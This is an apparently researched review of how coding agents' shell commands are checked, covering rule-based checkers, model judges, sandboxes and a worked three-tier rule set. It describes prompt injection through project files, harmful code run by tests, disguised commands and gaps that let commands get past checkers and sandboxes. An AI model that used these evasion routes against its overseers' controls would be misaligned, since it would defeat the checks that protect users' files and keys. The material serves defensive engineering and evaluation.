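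The system can also commit after every command, so the copy and the real files have less time to diverge. But the user then has to rely on a separate check of each command. YoloFS instead lets the user review all the changes together at the end, when it may be easier to judge whether they fit the task. However, those changes are more likely to conflict with any work the user did during the session.

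## How accurately do fixed rules sort commands in tests?

A checker can let a dangerous command run or stop a harmless one, so tests measure two rates. The detection rate is the share of dangerous commands that the checker stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that it stops. A detection rate means little on its own, because a checker that stopped every command would score 100%.

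### CARE's main test

*CARE* compares its scoring rules with nine other checkers on 549 Bash commands, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless. Of the dangerous commands, 137 come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques. Another 71 come from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky commands for coding agents, and the researchers added 12 well-known attacks. The harmless commands are 299 from NL2Bash, a public collection of commands with English descriptions, and 30 everyday developer commands such as `pip install`.

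| Checker | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 22 regular expressions | 17.27% (38) | 0% (0) | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, the strongest other rule system | 57.27% (126) | 0.30% (1) | 0.02 ms |
| *CARE*, rules alone | 75.91% (167) | 1.82% (6) | 0.34 ms |
| *CARE*, with a model for doubtful cases | 75.91% (167) | 0.91% (3) | 2.32 ms |
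| Language model judging every command | 67.27% (148) | 11.25% (37) | 45.90 ms |

The regular expressions never stopped a harmless command, but they missed 182 of the 220 dangerous ones. OpenClaw4Layer, which the researchers rebuilt from a published design, missed far fewer and raised almost no false alarms.

The model judge is Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that reads each command and answers "safe" or "dangerous". *CARE*'s rules stopped 19 more dangerous commands than this judge and 31 fewer harmless ones, in less than a hundredth of the time. A more capable model might do better. IBM's safety model Granite Guardian stopped 82.27% of the dangerous commands, more than the rules did, but it also stopped 45.90% of the harmless ones.

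The comparison favours *CARE* in one respect, because the researchers tuned its weights on other commands from the same collections. They never split commands made from the same template between tuning and testing, so the test contained no near-copies of the tuning examples. But the test commands were still of the same kinds as the tuning commands, which gave *CARE* an advantage over the ready-made safety models.

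False alarms add up when an agent works in several steps. The researchers also gave an agent 300 harmless tasks with up to five turns each. It completed 65.33% of them without a checker and 64.33% with *CARE*'s rules, which refused 16 commands. With the model judge, which refused 176 commands, it completed 57.67%.

These tests count a command as stopped whether the rules warn about it or deny it. In the main test, the rules stopped 173 commands, 117 with a warning and 56 with a denial. At most six of the warnings were for harmless commands, so at least 111 of the 167 dangerous commands detected got only a warning. For a three-tier checker, the detection rate therefore measures how many dangerous commands it keeps away from the real files, which is many more than it refuses.

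### What each kind of evidence adds

To measure the value of the four scores that *CARE* combines, the researchers switched them off one at a time:

| Evidence removed | Dangerous commands stopped (of 220) | Harmless commands stopped (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 6 |
| Structure | 161 | 6 |
| Risky patterns | 134 | 1 |
| Path | 116 | 5 |
| Meaning | 93 | 6 |

Without the meaning score, the rules no longer distinguish a program that lists files from one that erases a disk, unless the path or a pattern reveals the danger.

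The path score matters most for programs that are harmless on their own. `cat` only prints a file, so its meaning score is zero. If the file is a private key, the path score of 0.85 adds 0.255 to the total, which is enough for a warning. Without the path score, the rules would treat the key like any other text file unless a pattern matched.

The patterns caught 33 dangerous commands that the other evidence missed, but also caused most of the false alarms. At least three of the six harmless commands that the rules stopped used `rsync` to copy files to another machine, which is a normal way to publish a program and also a way to steal data.

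Of the 53 commands the rules missed, 30 reach outside the workspace. The rules stopped only 50 of the 80 commands in that group, but they stopped 35 of the 38 that access passwords or keys and 23 of the 26 that destroy data. The model judge did worse than the rules on most of these groups but caught 23 of the 24 commands that set something up to run later, compared with 18 for the rules. The researchers treat this grouping as approximate.

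Because the test includes so few destructive commands, it is better evidence about attacks than about an agent's own mistakes, which mostly damage files. It doesn't measure how well the rules would detect an ordinary deletion command aimed at the wrong project folder.

### Unfamiliar commands

The researchers also tested on three collections that they had not used for tuning. GTFOBins is a catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, and its 69 test entries cover only programs that the rule authors had set aside. The second collection contains 250 disguised versions of dangerous commands, and the third contains 123 snippets from Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code. The researchers paired each collection with an equal number of harmless commands.

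| Collection | 22 regular expressions: dangerous / harmless stopped | *CARE*'s rules: dangerous / harmless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins | 35% / 0% | 59% / 15.94% |
| Disguised commands | 39% / 0.40% | about 90% / 13.20% |
| Exploit-DB | 70% / 1.63% | 56% / 8.94% |

For GTFOBins and Exploit-DB, the paper publishes a score that combines detection with false positives. Their detection rates in the table are calculated from that score and the false-positive rate.

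*CARE*'s rules stopped between 9% and 16% of the harmless commands in this test, compared with under 2% in the main test, partly because the researchers made this test deliberately hard. Of the 547 harmless commands they drew from, 170 contain something that looks dangerous, such as the deletion of temporary files. Ordinary work may include fewer of these, but agents do delete temporary files and change permissions, so the main test's 1.82% is probably too low for some projects. The samples are also small, so the margin of error is up to 8.6 percentage points.

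On Exploit-DB, the 22 regular expressions stopped 86 of the 123 snippets, while *CARE*'s much larger rule set stopped 69. The snippets repeat a few standard destructive commands, which a short list can match very well. The ranking of two rule sets can therefore reverse when the test commands change.

### Attack commands written by a model

Real agents write their own commands instead of copying them from a catalogue. To imitate this, the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B harmful instructions from RedCode and saved 600 commands that it wrote in response. They ran the commands in a container and counted an attack as successful if the checker let the command through and it executed without failing:

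| Checker | Successful attacks (of 600) |
|---|---|
| None | 449 (74.83%) |
| List of 22 regular expressions | 436 (72.67%) |
| OpenClaw4Layer | 333 (55.50%) |
| *CARE*, with a model for doubtful cases | 315 (52.50%) |
| Language model judging every command | 308 (51.33%) |
| *CARE*, rules alone | 224 (37.33%) |

*CARE*'s rules prevented half of the 449 attacks that would otherwise have worked. This was the best result for any rule system, but well below the 76% detection rate in the main test. Granite Guardian reduced successful attacks further, to 26.33%, but it refused 71.83% of the commands and stopped more than half of the harmless commands in the tests on unfamiliar collections.

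Adding a model to *CARE* made the result worse because the model reviews only commands that the rules have flagged. It can confirm the block or release the command, but it can't stop a command that the rules have allowed.

In the main test, this arrangement helped slightly. The model reviewed 23 of the 117 warnings and released three, all harmless `rsync` commands, but a difference of three commands is too small to be statistically reliable. The test with 600 attacks contained no harmless commands, so every release was a mistake. The published refusal rates imply that the model released 92 commands, and 91 of them ran successfully.

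The researchers suggest that the model was lenient because it had also written the attacks, so their wording may have looked normal to it, but they didn't test this with a different judge. Two safety models from other companies, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, let through even more attacks, about 70%. Having written the attacks is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that models miss such commands.

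A model's review of the warnings can save the user a lot of trouble if most of them are false alarms, but keeping every warning in force is safer when an attacker is writing the commands.

### Jing's enforcement test

A correct verdict only protects files if the program that executes commands enforces it. Jing tested the whole chain, from verdict to execution, on Linux with 65 short scripts, of which the gate should refuse 57 and allow 8. The test system recorded the state of a set of decoy files before and after each script, so the result depended on both the gate's verdict and what happened to the files.

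| Setup | Scripts with forbidden effects | Harmless scripts stopped (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 25 | 0 |
| Gate, blocking only DENY | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, blocking DENY and ASK | 0 | 8 |
| AppArmor with a similar policy | 8 | 0 |

Of the 57 dangerous scripts, 25 had forbidden effects without the gate and none did with it. The other 32 had no effect that the test could detect even without the gate, so they cannot show whether the gate prevents harm.

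When the system also blocked commands with the verdict ASK, it stopped all eight harmless scripts because of comments and other standard text that a generator had added to each one. After Jing removed this text from the gate's input, the stricter setting stopped no harmless scripts.

AppArmor is a Linux feature that limits which files a program can use. It failed to block 8 of the 25 forbidden effects, partly because a program with permission to write in a folder can also destroy the files there. The gate did better because it can check individual operations within that folder.

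This test is good evidence that the enforcement works, but weak evidence about unfamiliar commands. Jing wrote both the rules and the test cases, and acknowledges that they may share blind spots. Even if the 25 cases were a random sample, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 13%. With only eight harmless scripts, the test could also miss a false-positive rate of 30%. The scripts also shared one set of files, so blocking one script could change the state of the files for the next.

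Results were more mixed on a less tailored set of commands. Jing translated 216 cases from an earlier Windows benchmark and found that the gate allowed 30 that should have been refused under the original benchmark. In 11 of them, the attack was in a document or script that the translated command only mentioned. Another nine contained translation errors. The remaining ten reflected differences between the two protection systems, and Jing considers only these to be possible gaps in the gate.

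The Windows benchmark shows that rules can leave many attacks for other protections to stop. It includes 117 executable commands that try to get around the rules. Jing counted 115 successes with no protection, 51 with simple text rules, 36 with the full rule layer and 9 after adding an operating-system sandbox. The last figure comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour, but a partial rerun in the real sandbox gave a similar rate.

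Every request for approval counts as approved in these figures, so a person might have stopped some of the 36. The rules stopped none of the 54 harmless tasks, while the sandbox stopped six.

### Rules against model judges

Fixed rules are clearly more consistent than language models. Jing gave three language models 150 of the Windows cases, five times each, and told them to require approval before anything dangerous. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

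The models also let through 53, 56 and 59 of the 59 commands designed to get around the rules in that test, but these counts again treat a request for approval as permission. In the later Linux study, Jing separated the two on 99 dangerous commands. The models would have run 4.0%, 24.2% and 52.5% of them immediately, and many of their other answers were requests for approval. These results are only a rough guide to the named models, because Jing used an outside service that did not verify which model was answering.

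Wu and colleagues independently tested the version of *CARE* that uses a model for doubtful cases. On the SABER benchmark, 15.0% of tasks ended in harm with this checker, compared with 19.7% without any approval. The rate was between 16.0% and 18.8% with three safety models, and 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode. *CARE*, which relies mostly on fixed rules, therefore performed about as well as the best model-based checker that also judges commands before they run.

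The benefit was much smaller than one would expect from *CARE*'s own test. The checker prevented about a quarter of the harm, and the share of tasks that agents completed safely fell from 57.4% to 47.9%. SABER's tasks start from legitimate requests, so the dangerous commands often look more ordinary than those in a catalogue of attacks. *CARE* made almost no difference on the 102 tasks where a tool secretly damages a file, with 69.6% ending in harm compared with 71.6% without approval.

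Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested the command lists in real products by switching them on and off. They used six coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, and planted misleading instructions in the project files. Each protection had its own tasks:

| Protection | Change in attack success | Change in completed work |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed commands | −48.1 points | −1.5 points |
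| List of banned commands | −40.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Model reviewing permission requests, compared with automatic approval | −66.4 points | −18.3 points |

Completed work is measured as the share of checks that the finished task passed. Banning commands raised this share partly because some attacks also spoiled the work. For example, with the ban in place, some agents no longer copied a signing key into a report that was supposed to be safe to share.

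The command lists reduced completed work less than the model reviewer did, but the comparison is loose because the tasks were different. Each row is based on only two tasks, and all the tools used the same underlying model. In the test of allowed commands, the planted instructions also told the agent to run programs that were not on the list. The results show that a suitable list can stop an expected attack with little loss of completed work, but they do not measure how often real lists would be suitable.

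### What the error rates mean for 10,000 commands

In *CARE*'s main test, 40% of the commands were dangerous. An agent's everyday work contains far fewer, and this changes what a false-positive rate means in practice. The paper gives an example with 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous. For the full version with a model, the result is:

```
dangerous and stopped:    100 × 75.91%  ≈ 76
dangerous and missed:     100 − 76      = 24
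harmless but stopped:   9,900 × 0.91%   ≈ 90
```

More than half of the stopped commands would be harmless, even though the false-positive rate is below 1%. In the main test, only 3 of the 170 stopped commands were harmless.

Using the rules alone would double the false alarms to about 180. The model judge would stop 67 dangerous commands and about 1,100 harmless ones, so fewer than 6% of the commands it stopped would be dangerous. The 22 regular expressions would stop only 17 dangerous commands. They had no false alarms among the 329 harmless commands in the test, but their true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms here.

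The 1% is only an illustration, since the paper has no measurement of how often agents propose dangerous commands. If the true share were 0.1%, the full version of *CARE* would stop about eight dangerous commands and about 90 harmless ones. The false-positive rate could also be higher than in the main test. The rules reached 13.20% in the test with disguised commands, and at that rate they would stop about 1,300 of 9,900 harmless commands.

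### What a copy tier would change

With a copy tier, a false alarm costs only the time needed to make a copy, so the checker can afford to be much more suspicious. None of the papers calculates how much this is worth, but a rough estimate is possible by combining *CARE*'s error rates with Yan's timing of 1.82 seconds per copy. Suppose a developer uses *CARE*'s rules alone and lowers the threshold for a warning from 0.15 to 0.10. For the same 10,000 commands, the results would be:

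| | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands flagged (of 100) | 76 | 97 | 21 |
| Harmless commands flagged (of 9,900) | 180 | 2,287 | 2,107 |

Without a copy tier, the lower threshold would mean about 2,100 more refusals or approval prompts. The checker would then stop 23% of harmless commands. At that rate, an agent in Claude Code would reach the limit of 20 refusals in a session after about 90 commands. With a copy tier, the extra harmless commands would run after a short delay:

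```
2,107 × 1.82 seconds ≈ 3,835 seconds ≈ 64 minutes
```

This is less than half a second per command on average, or about three minutes for each additional dangerous command that the checker keeps away from the real files. Spending three minutes is worthwhile if the command would have destroyed an afternoon's work. If only 0.1% of commands were dangerous, the time would rise to about half an hour for each additional dangerous command kept away.

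The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The error rates from *CARE*'s main test also apply to the agent's commands.
- The project is about 250 MB, as in Yan's test, and the system makes one copy at a time. At the same speed, the copies for a 5 GB project would take about 21 hours. With a container snapshot like the one Wu and colleagues use, which adds about half a second per allowed command, the total would be about 18 minutes.
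- The system recognises damage in the copy and discards it. Yan's prototype would keep the result of a harmful command that finished without an error.
- The damage stays in files that the copy covers.

The last assumption is the most doubtful because the commands flagged only at the lower threshold include ordinary network transfers. Discarding the copy does not undo a transfer that sends out a password.

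Blocking the network in the copy would prevent this, but it would also stop a lot of useful work. When Zhu and colleagues cut off the network in their test, attack success fell from 57.1% to 0.8%, but completed work fell by 24.5 points, almost entirely because the tasks needed a connection. Even with exceptions for package servers, some of the 2,107 harmless commands would probably still need a person's approval.

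## What can a rule not tell from the text of a command?

Better rules could have prevented some of the errors in these tests, but not all of them, because a command's text often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it will do harm. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old build results and recompile a program. In two projects, the agent proposes the same line, `make clean && make`. The program `make` follows instructions stored in the project, so the line can be harmless in one and destructive in the other. A checker that receives only the text has to give the same result for both. A request to edit a file with a built-in tool is easier to judge because it contains the whole change.

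### Code in other files

`npm test` is an everyday example. It runs the tests of a JavaScript project, but `npm` first has to look up what "test" means in the project's `package.json` file, which might contain this:

```json
{
  "scripts": {
    "test": "node tests/run.js"
  }
}
```

In this example, `npm test` starts `node`, which runs `tests/run.js`, which then loads the tests and the libraries they use. The agent edits many of these files as part of its normal work, so a permission the user gave last week also covers code the agent wrote a minute ago, as well as code a stranger added to one of the libraries. But if a rule forbids `npm test`, the agent can't find out whether its changes work.

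Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, measured both problems on Python projects. Their agent worked on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that includes tests for checking each solution. They combined these tasks with 340 attacks. In a quarter of the attacks, the project contained harmful code that ran when the agent ran the tests or loaded the project. In another quarter, the agent had access to a tool that did what it advertised but also did damage. The table shows how defences that don't observe a command's effects performed on these two groups:

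| Defence | Successful attacks through project code | Successful attacks through a tool | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | None | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec, a set of fixed rules | 20% | 89.41% | 25.87% | 63.53% |
| Drift, which uses a model to compare calls with a plan | 100% | 100% | 1.04% | 67.06% |
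| Llama Guard 4, a model that judges each call | 17.65% | 12.94% | 71.57% | 1.18% |

A harmful test run and a harmless one can start with the same command, so a checker that reads only the command can't stop one without stopping the other. The fixed rules stopped most attacks through project code, but mainly because one rule refused every command that started Python. The agent then had to submit mostly untested work. The language models didn't solve the problem either. Drift let all these attacks through, and Llama Guard refused so many calls that the agent could barely work.

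### Names and programs

The first word of a command is usually a program's name, and the shell runs the first program with that name that it finds in a list of folders. The same word can therefore start different programs on two computers, or on one computer before and after an installation. Someone can also rename a program or write another that does the same job. Wang and Zheng therefore treat a program's name and arguments as a useful signal but "not a containment boundary".

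The program fingerprints in Jing's gate can reveal a renamed copy, but the gate can base a verdict on them only if someone keeps a register of known programs up to date.

This problem is also why Anthropic warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary. Built-in checks can fail as well. *CARE* cites CVE-2025-66032, a flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.93 that let commands bypass the read-only check.

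### Sequences and effects outside the files

Downloading a file, making it executable and starting it are normal steps in installing software, but an attacker can use them to install a harmful program. *CARE* excludes such sequences from its scope, along with gradual data theft and commands that change the environment for later ones. Its checker checks each command separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it may catch a step in such a sequence, but only if that step looks dangerous by itself.

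Jing's gate has the same limit even within a single line. If one statement sets a variable, the gate doesn't use the new value when it checks the next one.

Fixed rules can account for history if the system keeps a record. Tether does this with its labels for sensitive data, but it has to observe commands as they run. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a policy system for agents, classifies 95% of the policies that link several events as context-dependent.

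Effects beyond changes to files are also hard to identify from a command's text. A network command may name no file, and the web address it contains may not be where the data comes from, because a server can redirect the request. Anthropic describes rules that try to restrict a command's arguments as fragile. It suggests blocking the usual download programs and letting the agent fetch pages from approved sites through a built-in tool. Users who need a firm limit still have to restrict the sandbox's network access.

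### Reading the script as well

One way to handle indirect execution is to read the script as well as the command that starts it. Jing's enforcement test did this, because a gate that receives only a script's file name cannot judge what the script does.

This worked for short shell scripts, although comments and other standard text accounted for all 532 of the gate's requests for approval. Jing's filter removed such text, but a less carefully written one could remove a real command.

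To predict what `npm test` will do, the checker would have to follow the code from `package.json` to the test program, the tests and all their libraries. Most of this code isn't written in the shell's language, and no checker can predict what every possible program will do. The files could also change after the checker has read them, so the harness would have to prevent changes until the command finished. Reading the code before running it is therefore worthwhile for a ten-line script but not for a large test suite.

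### A sandbox under every tier

A sandbox's limits apply regardless of a command's text. NVIDIA's AI security team points out that a checker in the harness can't control a program that another program has started, whereas operating-system limits cover every process in the sandbox. If `npm test` runs without access to the user's keys or the network, a harmful test can't steal the keys, whichever file contains the code.

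The run tier needs these limits as much as the copy tier does, because rules put a command there when its text looks harmless, and the text can be misleading. Codex's `allow` rules remove those limits. `git status` works in a sandbox, and a command that needs the network can have an exception for a particular server. *CARE* assumes that the operating system provides separate protection, and describes its own rules as "partial risk reduction rather than complete containment".

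The sandbox should also protect the checker by keeping its rules and logs where the agent's commands can't write. When Jing ran the test scripts without the gate, one of them erased the file of results so far, destroying 47 rows. The test system wasn't monitoring that folder, so it recorded that the script had done nothing.

A tool like Sandlock adds little time because it starts in a few milliseconds. Common programs such as `make`, `node` and the Python test program `pytest` ran unmodified in it once they had access to their temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng have not tested a wide range of programs. Sandlock also requires Linux 6.12 or later. *ActPlane* notes that operating-system limits return errors that agents find hard to interpret. An agent may try to repair a test that failed only because the sandbox blocked a file.

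A sandbox still leaves some of the gaps open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws a comparison with a web browser, where the operating system can restrict which folders the browser writes to, but the browser itself has to control which cookies go to which website. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that the operating system can't distinguish a file write that follows the user's request from one that follows a planted instruction. Ordinary limits also don't handle sequences well. According to *ContractWarden* (2026), the standard Linux mechanisms don't automatically express a rule that cuts off the network after a process reads a particular file and still applies when the data passes through another file.

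*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines a project in which an agent had to build a research program without reading part of its source code. Permission rules and a sandbox each covered some routes to the protected files that the other missed. Only the rules covered the agent's built-in tool for reading files. Neither covered five other routes, all through programs the agent was allowed to use, including the build. The sandbox couldn't block the files because the compiler had to read them.

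### Deciding at the level of system calls

A supervisor can also make decisions while a command is running, by examining each system call (such as a request to open a file) before the operating system carries it out.

Sandlock enforces fixed limits through the operating system and sends only the remaining decisions to a supervisor. Wang and Zheng give the example of `npm install`, which needs the network to download libraries, followed by tests that don't need it. One fixed policy for both steps would either block the downloads or give the tests network access they don't need. Sandlock's supervisor can instead remove network access for the rest of the run once the test program starts. This handles one case where the right limits change partway through a sequence, but the network stays on if the supervisor doesn't recognise the test program.

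Sandlock can also give different limits to programs joined by a pipe. For example, one program might read private data without network access and pass a summary to another that can use the network but can't open the original files. Whoever writes the policy has to choose a sensible division, and Sandlock doesn't check what passes through the pipe.

Sending network traffic through the supervisor raised the median time for a small message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds. This is negligible next to a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Writing policies for each kind of task is probably a greater burden.

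Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer combines fixed rules with a language model. It reduces each system call to an operation, a target and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write. It then looks for a match among 60 standing permissions and its earlier decisions in the same task. If nothing matches, the model judges whether the action is safe and necessary for the task. A task without an attack involved an average of 28,167 decisions, of which the model made fewer than eight.

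With AgentBouncer, 10.59% of all 340 attacks succeeded, compared with 99.41% without a defence. Of the attacks through project code, 7.06% succeeded with AgentBouncer. The agent solved 72.94% of tasks when it wasn't attacked, about the same as without a defence. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but this made only 0.25% of harmless calls fail, because programs can often continue after a single denial. For example, `ls` shows a user's ID number if it can't look up the name.

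This protection raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the language model cost by 38%, or about a third of a cent. The study tested only one agent and one set of attacks, so the results may differ with other agents or attacks.

The decision has to come before the system call takes effect. Joos and Pradel also tested AgentSentinel, which examines events after they happen and stops the responsible process. In 24 attacks, the full damage was done before the process stopped.

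The researchers also switched off AgentBouncer's model and denied everything outside the standing permissions. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of the tasks. This result understates how well fixed rules can do, because the permissions didn't let the agent write to the project it was supposed to repair, and an extra rule could have allowed that. Other cases are harder to handle with a fixed rule. An agent changing the user's shell settings needs to write to the startup file `~/.bashrc`, while an agent updating a project's documentation doesn't. A fixed rule about that file will be wrong for one of these tasks unless the user changes it each time.

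System calls show what a program is doing, but not always why. Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer consisted of a step that wasn't clearly harmful alone, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The model also had no access to the content a program was writing, and 5 of the 20 attempts to put harmful code in `~/.bashrc` succeeded. The problem of steps that are harmful only in sequence therefore remains, although it affects far fewer attacks.

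### What rules can still do

Once every command runs in a sandbox, the rules no longer have to keep a hostile program away from the user's keys. They still sort commands with very little computation, and an agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to disguise its commands.

Rules can also prevent harm that the sandbox allows. If a command can contact GitHub to read a pull request, it may also be able to merge one, and a ban on `gh pr merge` will stop the agent from merging in the usual way. The refusal message can include an alternative, unlike an error from the operating system.

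Permissions require more caution than bans, because the sandbox still limits the damage if a ban misses a form of a command. Permission to run a command such as `npm test` should never remove the sandbox. The safest general choice is to run `npm test` in the copy tier, without a network connection and with access only to the project, the programs it needs and temporary folders. If the tests need a database or an online service, the user has to allow that connection and accept that any code in the tests can use it.

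## How is a three-tier rule set written, tested and maintained?

For example, a developer named Ana works on a small online shop. Its code is in the folder `/home/ana/shop` and is tracked with Git. She uses `npm` to install libraries and run tests, and `npm run deploy` to upload the finished site to a hosting service. She wants a coding agent to work on the shop without asking her about every command.

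Every command runs in a sandbox. In the run tier, the sandbox makes all files read-only and blocks the network. This works because Ana puts a command in this tier only if all it does is read. In the copy tier, a command can write to a disposable copy of the project and connect to `npm`'s package server, but to nothing else. After each command, the system checks the changes in the copy and applies the acceptable ones to the real files before the next command starts. Otherwise, a command in the run tier would read outdated files.

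To choose a tier for a command that has an effect, Ana asks two questions:

- Can the system undo the effect?
- Does the effect stay on this computer?

Ana puts the command in the copy tier if both answers are yes and forbids it otherwise. Commands that only read go in the run tier, but anything they print leaves the computer because the agent's model runs on another company's servers. Ana accepts this for source code but not for passwords.

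### Fifteen rules

The numbers below are only labels, because the strictest matching rule applies regardless of order. "In the project" refers to a path's location after the system follows any links.

```
     TIER       COMMAND                    CONDITION
 1   run        ls, cat, head, wc, grep    every path is in the project
 2   run        git status, diff, log
 3   copy       npm test
 4   copy       npm run build
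 5   copy       npm install
 6   copy       sed -i
 7   copy       rm, mv                     every path is in the project
 8   forbidden  rm, mv                     any path is outside the project
 9   forbidden  any command                output goes to a file outside the project
10   forbidden  any command                names .env or a key file
11   forbidden  git push
12   forbidden  npm publish
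13   forbidden  npm run deploy
14   forbidden  mkfs, fdisk
15   forbidden  sudo
     copy       anything else
```

Tests and builds are in the disposable-copy tier because they execute whatever code the project contains. `npm install` also runs code from strangers, and the sandbox restricts its network requests to the package server. Yan's prototype puts `sed -i`, which edits a file in place, in the same tier.

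The rules for `rm`, which deletes files, and `mv`, which moves them, depend on what the disposable copy covers. Ana's copy contains only the project, so the system couldn't restore a folder outside it. If an overlay covered the whole filesystem, the system could restore that folder too, and Ana could move rule 8 to the copy tier.

Formatting a disk with `mkfs` or changing its partitions with `fdisk` affects only this computer, but the system can't undo it. The commands in rules 11 to 13 can't be undone by the system either, and they also affect things outside this computer. `git push` sends commits to a server, where colleagues may download them within minutes, `npm publish` releases a package to the public, and a deployment changes the shop that customers are using. Ana runs these commands herself. She also forbids `sudo`, because a command with administrator rights might be able to remove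 the limits that the other tiers depend on.

Rules 3 to 7 give the same tier as the fallback, so they have no effect yet. They would matter if someone later put all `npm` commands in the run tier to save time. `npm test` would then match both rules, and the stricter one would keep it in the disposable copy.

### Thirteen commands

| Command | Matching rules | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn "price" src` | 1 | Run |
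| `cat .env` | 1, 10 | Forbidden |
| `npm test` | 3 | Copy |
| `npm install express` | 5 | Copy |
| `sed -i 's/2025/2026/' src/footer.html` | 6 | Copy |
| `rm -r dist` | 7 | Copy |
| `rm -r ../old-shop` | 8 | Forbidden |
| `git status && git push origin main` | 2, 11 | Forbidden |
| `npm run deploy` | 13 | Forbidden |
| `mkfs /dev/sdb1` | 14 | Forbidden |
| `echo "127.0.0.1 shop.test" >> /etc/hosts` | 9 | Forbidden |
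| `node scripts/resize-images.js` | None | Copy |
| `grep -rn "price" src 2> /dev/null` | 1, 9 | Forbidden |

If a line combines `git status` with `git push`, the harness refuses the whole line because the push is forbidden. The agent can still propose `git status`, which is harmless, on its own. If a line combines a command from the run tier with one from the copy tier, the whole line runs in the disposable copy.

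The `echo` command only prints text, but the shell can append that text to `/etc/hosts`, a system file that links names to network addresses. A web developer might do this to test a site under its own name, so the agent could easily propose it for a legitimate reason. The change would still affect a file that is shared by every program on the computer and lies outside the disposable copy.

No rule mentions the script that resizes images. If it damages the originals, the system can discard the copy.

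The verdict on the last command is wrong. It is the same search as in the first row, except that `2>` redirects error messages and `/dev/null` discards them. Rule 9 treats `/dev/null` as an ordinary file outside the project, so it refuses a search that changes nothing.

Adding a permission for this search wouldn't help, because rule 9 would still match and is stricter. Ana has to narrow the ban:

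```
 9   forbidden  any command    output goes to a file outside the project,
                               other than /dev/null
```

The search now runs. Exempting the whole `/dev` folder would have been a serious mistake, because disks also appear there as files and writing to one can destroy its contents.

### Tests for the rules

Ana can save the thirteen commands with their correct tiers and have a program check, after every change to the rules, that each command still gets its correct tier. If she later widens the exception in rule 9 too far, the test with `/etc/hosts` may reveal it.

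Codex offers two kinds of test. The `match` and `not_match` examples in a rule show whether that rule covers the right commands, but the final verdict also depends on the other rules. For that, a user can run `codex execpolicy check`:

```
codex execpolicy check --pretty \
  --rules ~/.codex/rules/default.rules \
  -- gh pr merge 7888
```

The command to check comes after the last `--`. According to OpenAI, the output contains the strictest decision, all the matching rules and their justifications. It is in JSON, so a script can compare it with the expected result. The user can also name several rule files to see their combined effect, which is useful when a developer uses personal rules alongside a team's.

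A good set of tests contains pairs of commands. In Jing's test tables, different spellings of the same effect must get the same verdict, while similar spellings with different effects must get different verdicts. For example, `rm -r dist` and `rm -r /home/ana/shop/dist` delete the same folder, so Ana's rules should send both to the copy tier. `rm -r ../old-shop` starts with the same words but must be refused, so a rule that checks only for `rm` would fail.

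Jing also pairs deliberately broken input with valid input. A checker that refused everything would pass a test made only of broken commands.

Some of the errors these tables exposed were in the test system. The tables used the pipe character to separate columns, so one row that contained a pipe silently disappeared, which left no test for piped commands in any table. In another case, two parts of the system interpreted the same field differently, and one request got opposite verdicts depending on how it reached the gate. The 313 commands that Jing had inherited from the Windows study revealed neither problem.

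A false prediction led Jing to find a more dangerous error. When part of the system failed to parse a command, it lost the error signal and passed on an empty list of arguments. The gate then had no target to check, so it didn't refuse the command. Jing made the system refuse such commands. Over the series of changes that included this repair, the number of inherited commands that the gate wrongly allowed fell from 42 to 30. Any test set would therefore benefit from including a command that the checker can't parse.

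### Damaging the rules on purpose

Even if every test passes, there may be too few of them. Mutation testing checks for this by making a small, deliberate change to the rules and running the tests again. If no test fails, the tests have missed the change and could also miss a real mistake of the same kind.

Here are six changes to Ana's rules:

| Change | Do the thirteen tests catch it? |
|---|---|
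| Delete rule 11, on `git push` | Yes, the compound command moves to the copy tier |
| Change the fallback from copy to run | Yes, the image script runs on the real files |
| Let the first matching rule win | Yes, `cat .env` runs because rule 1 comes before rule 10 |
| Remove `mv` from rule 8 | No |
| Delete rule 12, on `npm publish` | No |
| Delete rule 3, on `npm test` | No |

The fourth change survives because no test moves a file from outside the project, and the fifth because no test publishes a package. Ana can fix both by adding a test command for each. The sixth, which removes rule 3, is harder to catch because it doesn't change any command's tier. Without the rule, `npm test` falls through to the fallback, which also sends it to the copy tier. Ana would still want to know if the rule disappeared, because it protects against a future change.

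A test can check the reason for a decision as well as the tier. For example, a test that expects "copy, because of rule 3" fails if the checker reports the fallback as the reason instead.

Jing added tests of the gate's explanations after six altered versions had survived because they changed only the explanation. The new tests caught five of the six. To check that these tests worked, Jing also made two changes that affected only an explanation's wording, and one test caught each.

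The full campaign used 50 altered versions of the gate, and the tests caught 46 (92%). These are the four that survived:

- One concerned the list of programs that can run commands with another user's rights. The list was incomplete, and no test involved the missing program.
- One changed how the gate chooses a zone when a path falls under two of them. The correct rule uses the longer, more specific folder path and the altered one used the shorter, but the verdicts in the tests were the same either way.
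- One stopped following links in the paths that an agent declares in advance. No test declared a path that went through a link.
- One ignored a signal that a wildcard had expanded to several files. Whether the tests caught this depended on which files were in the test folder.

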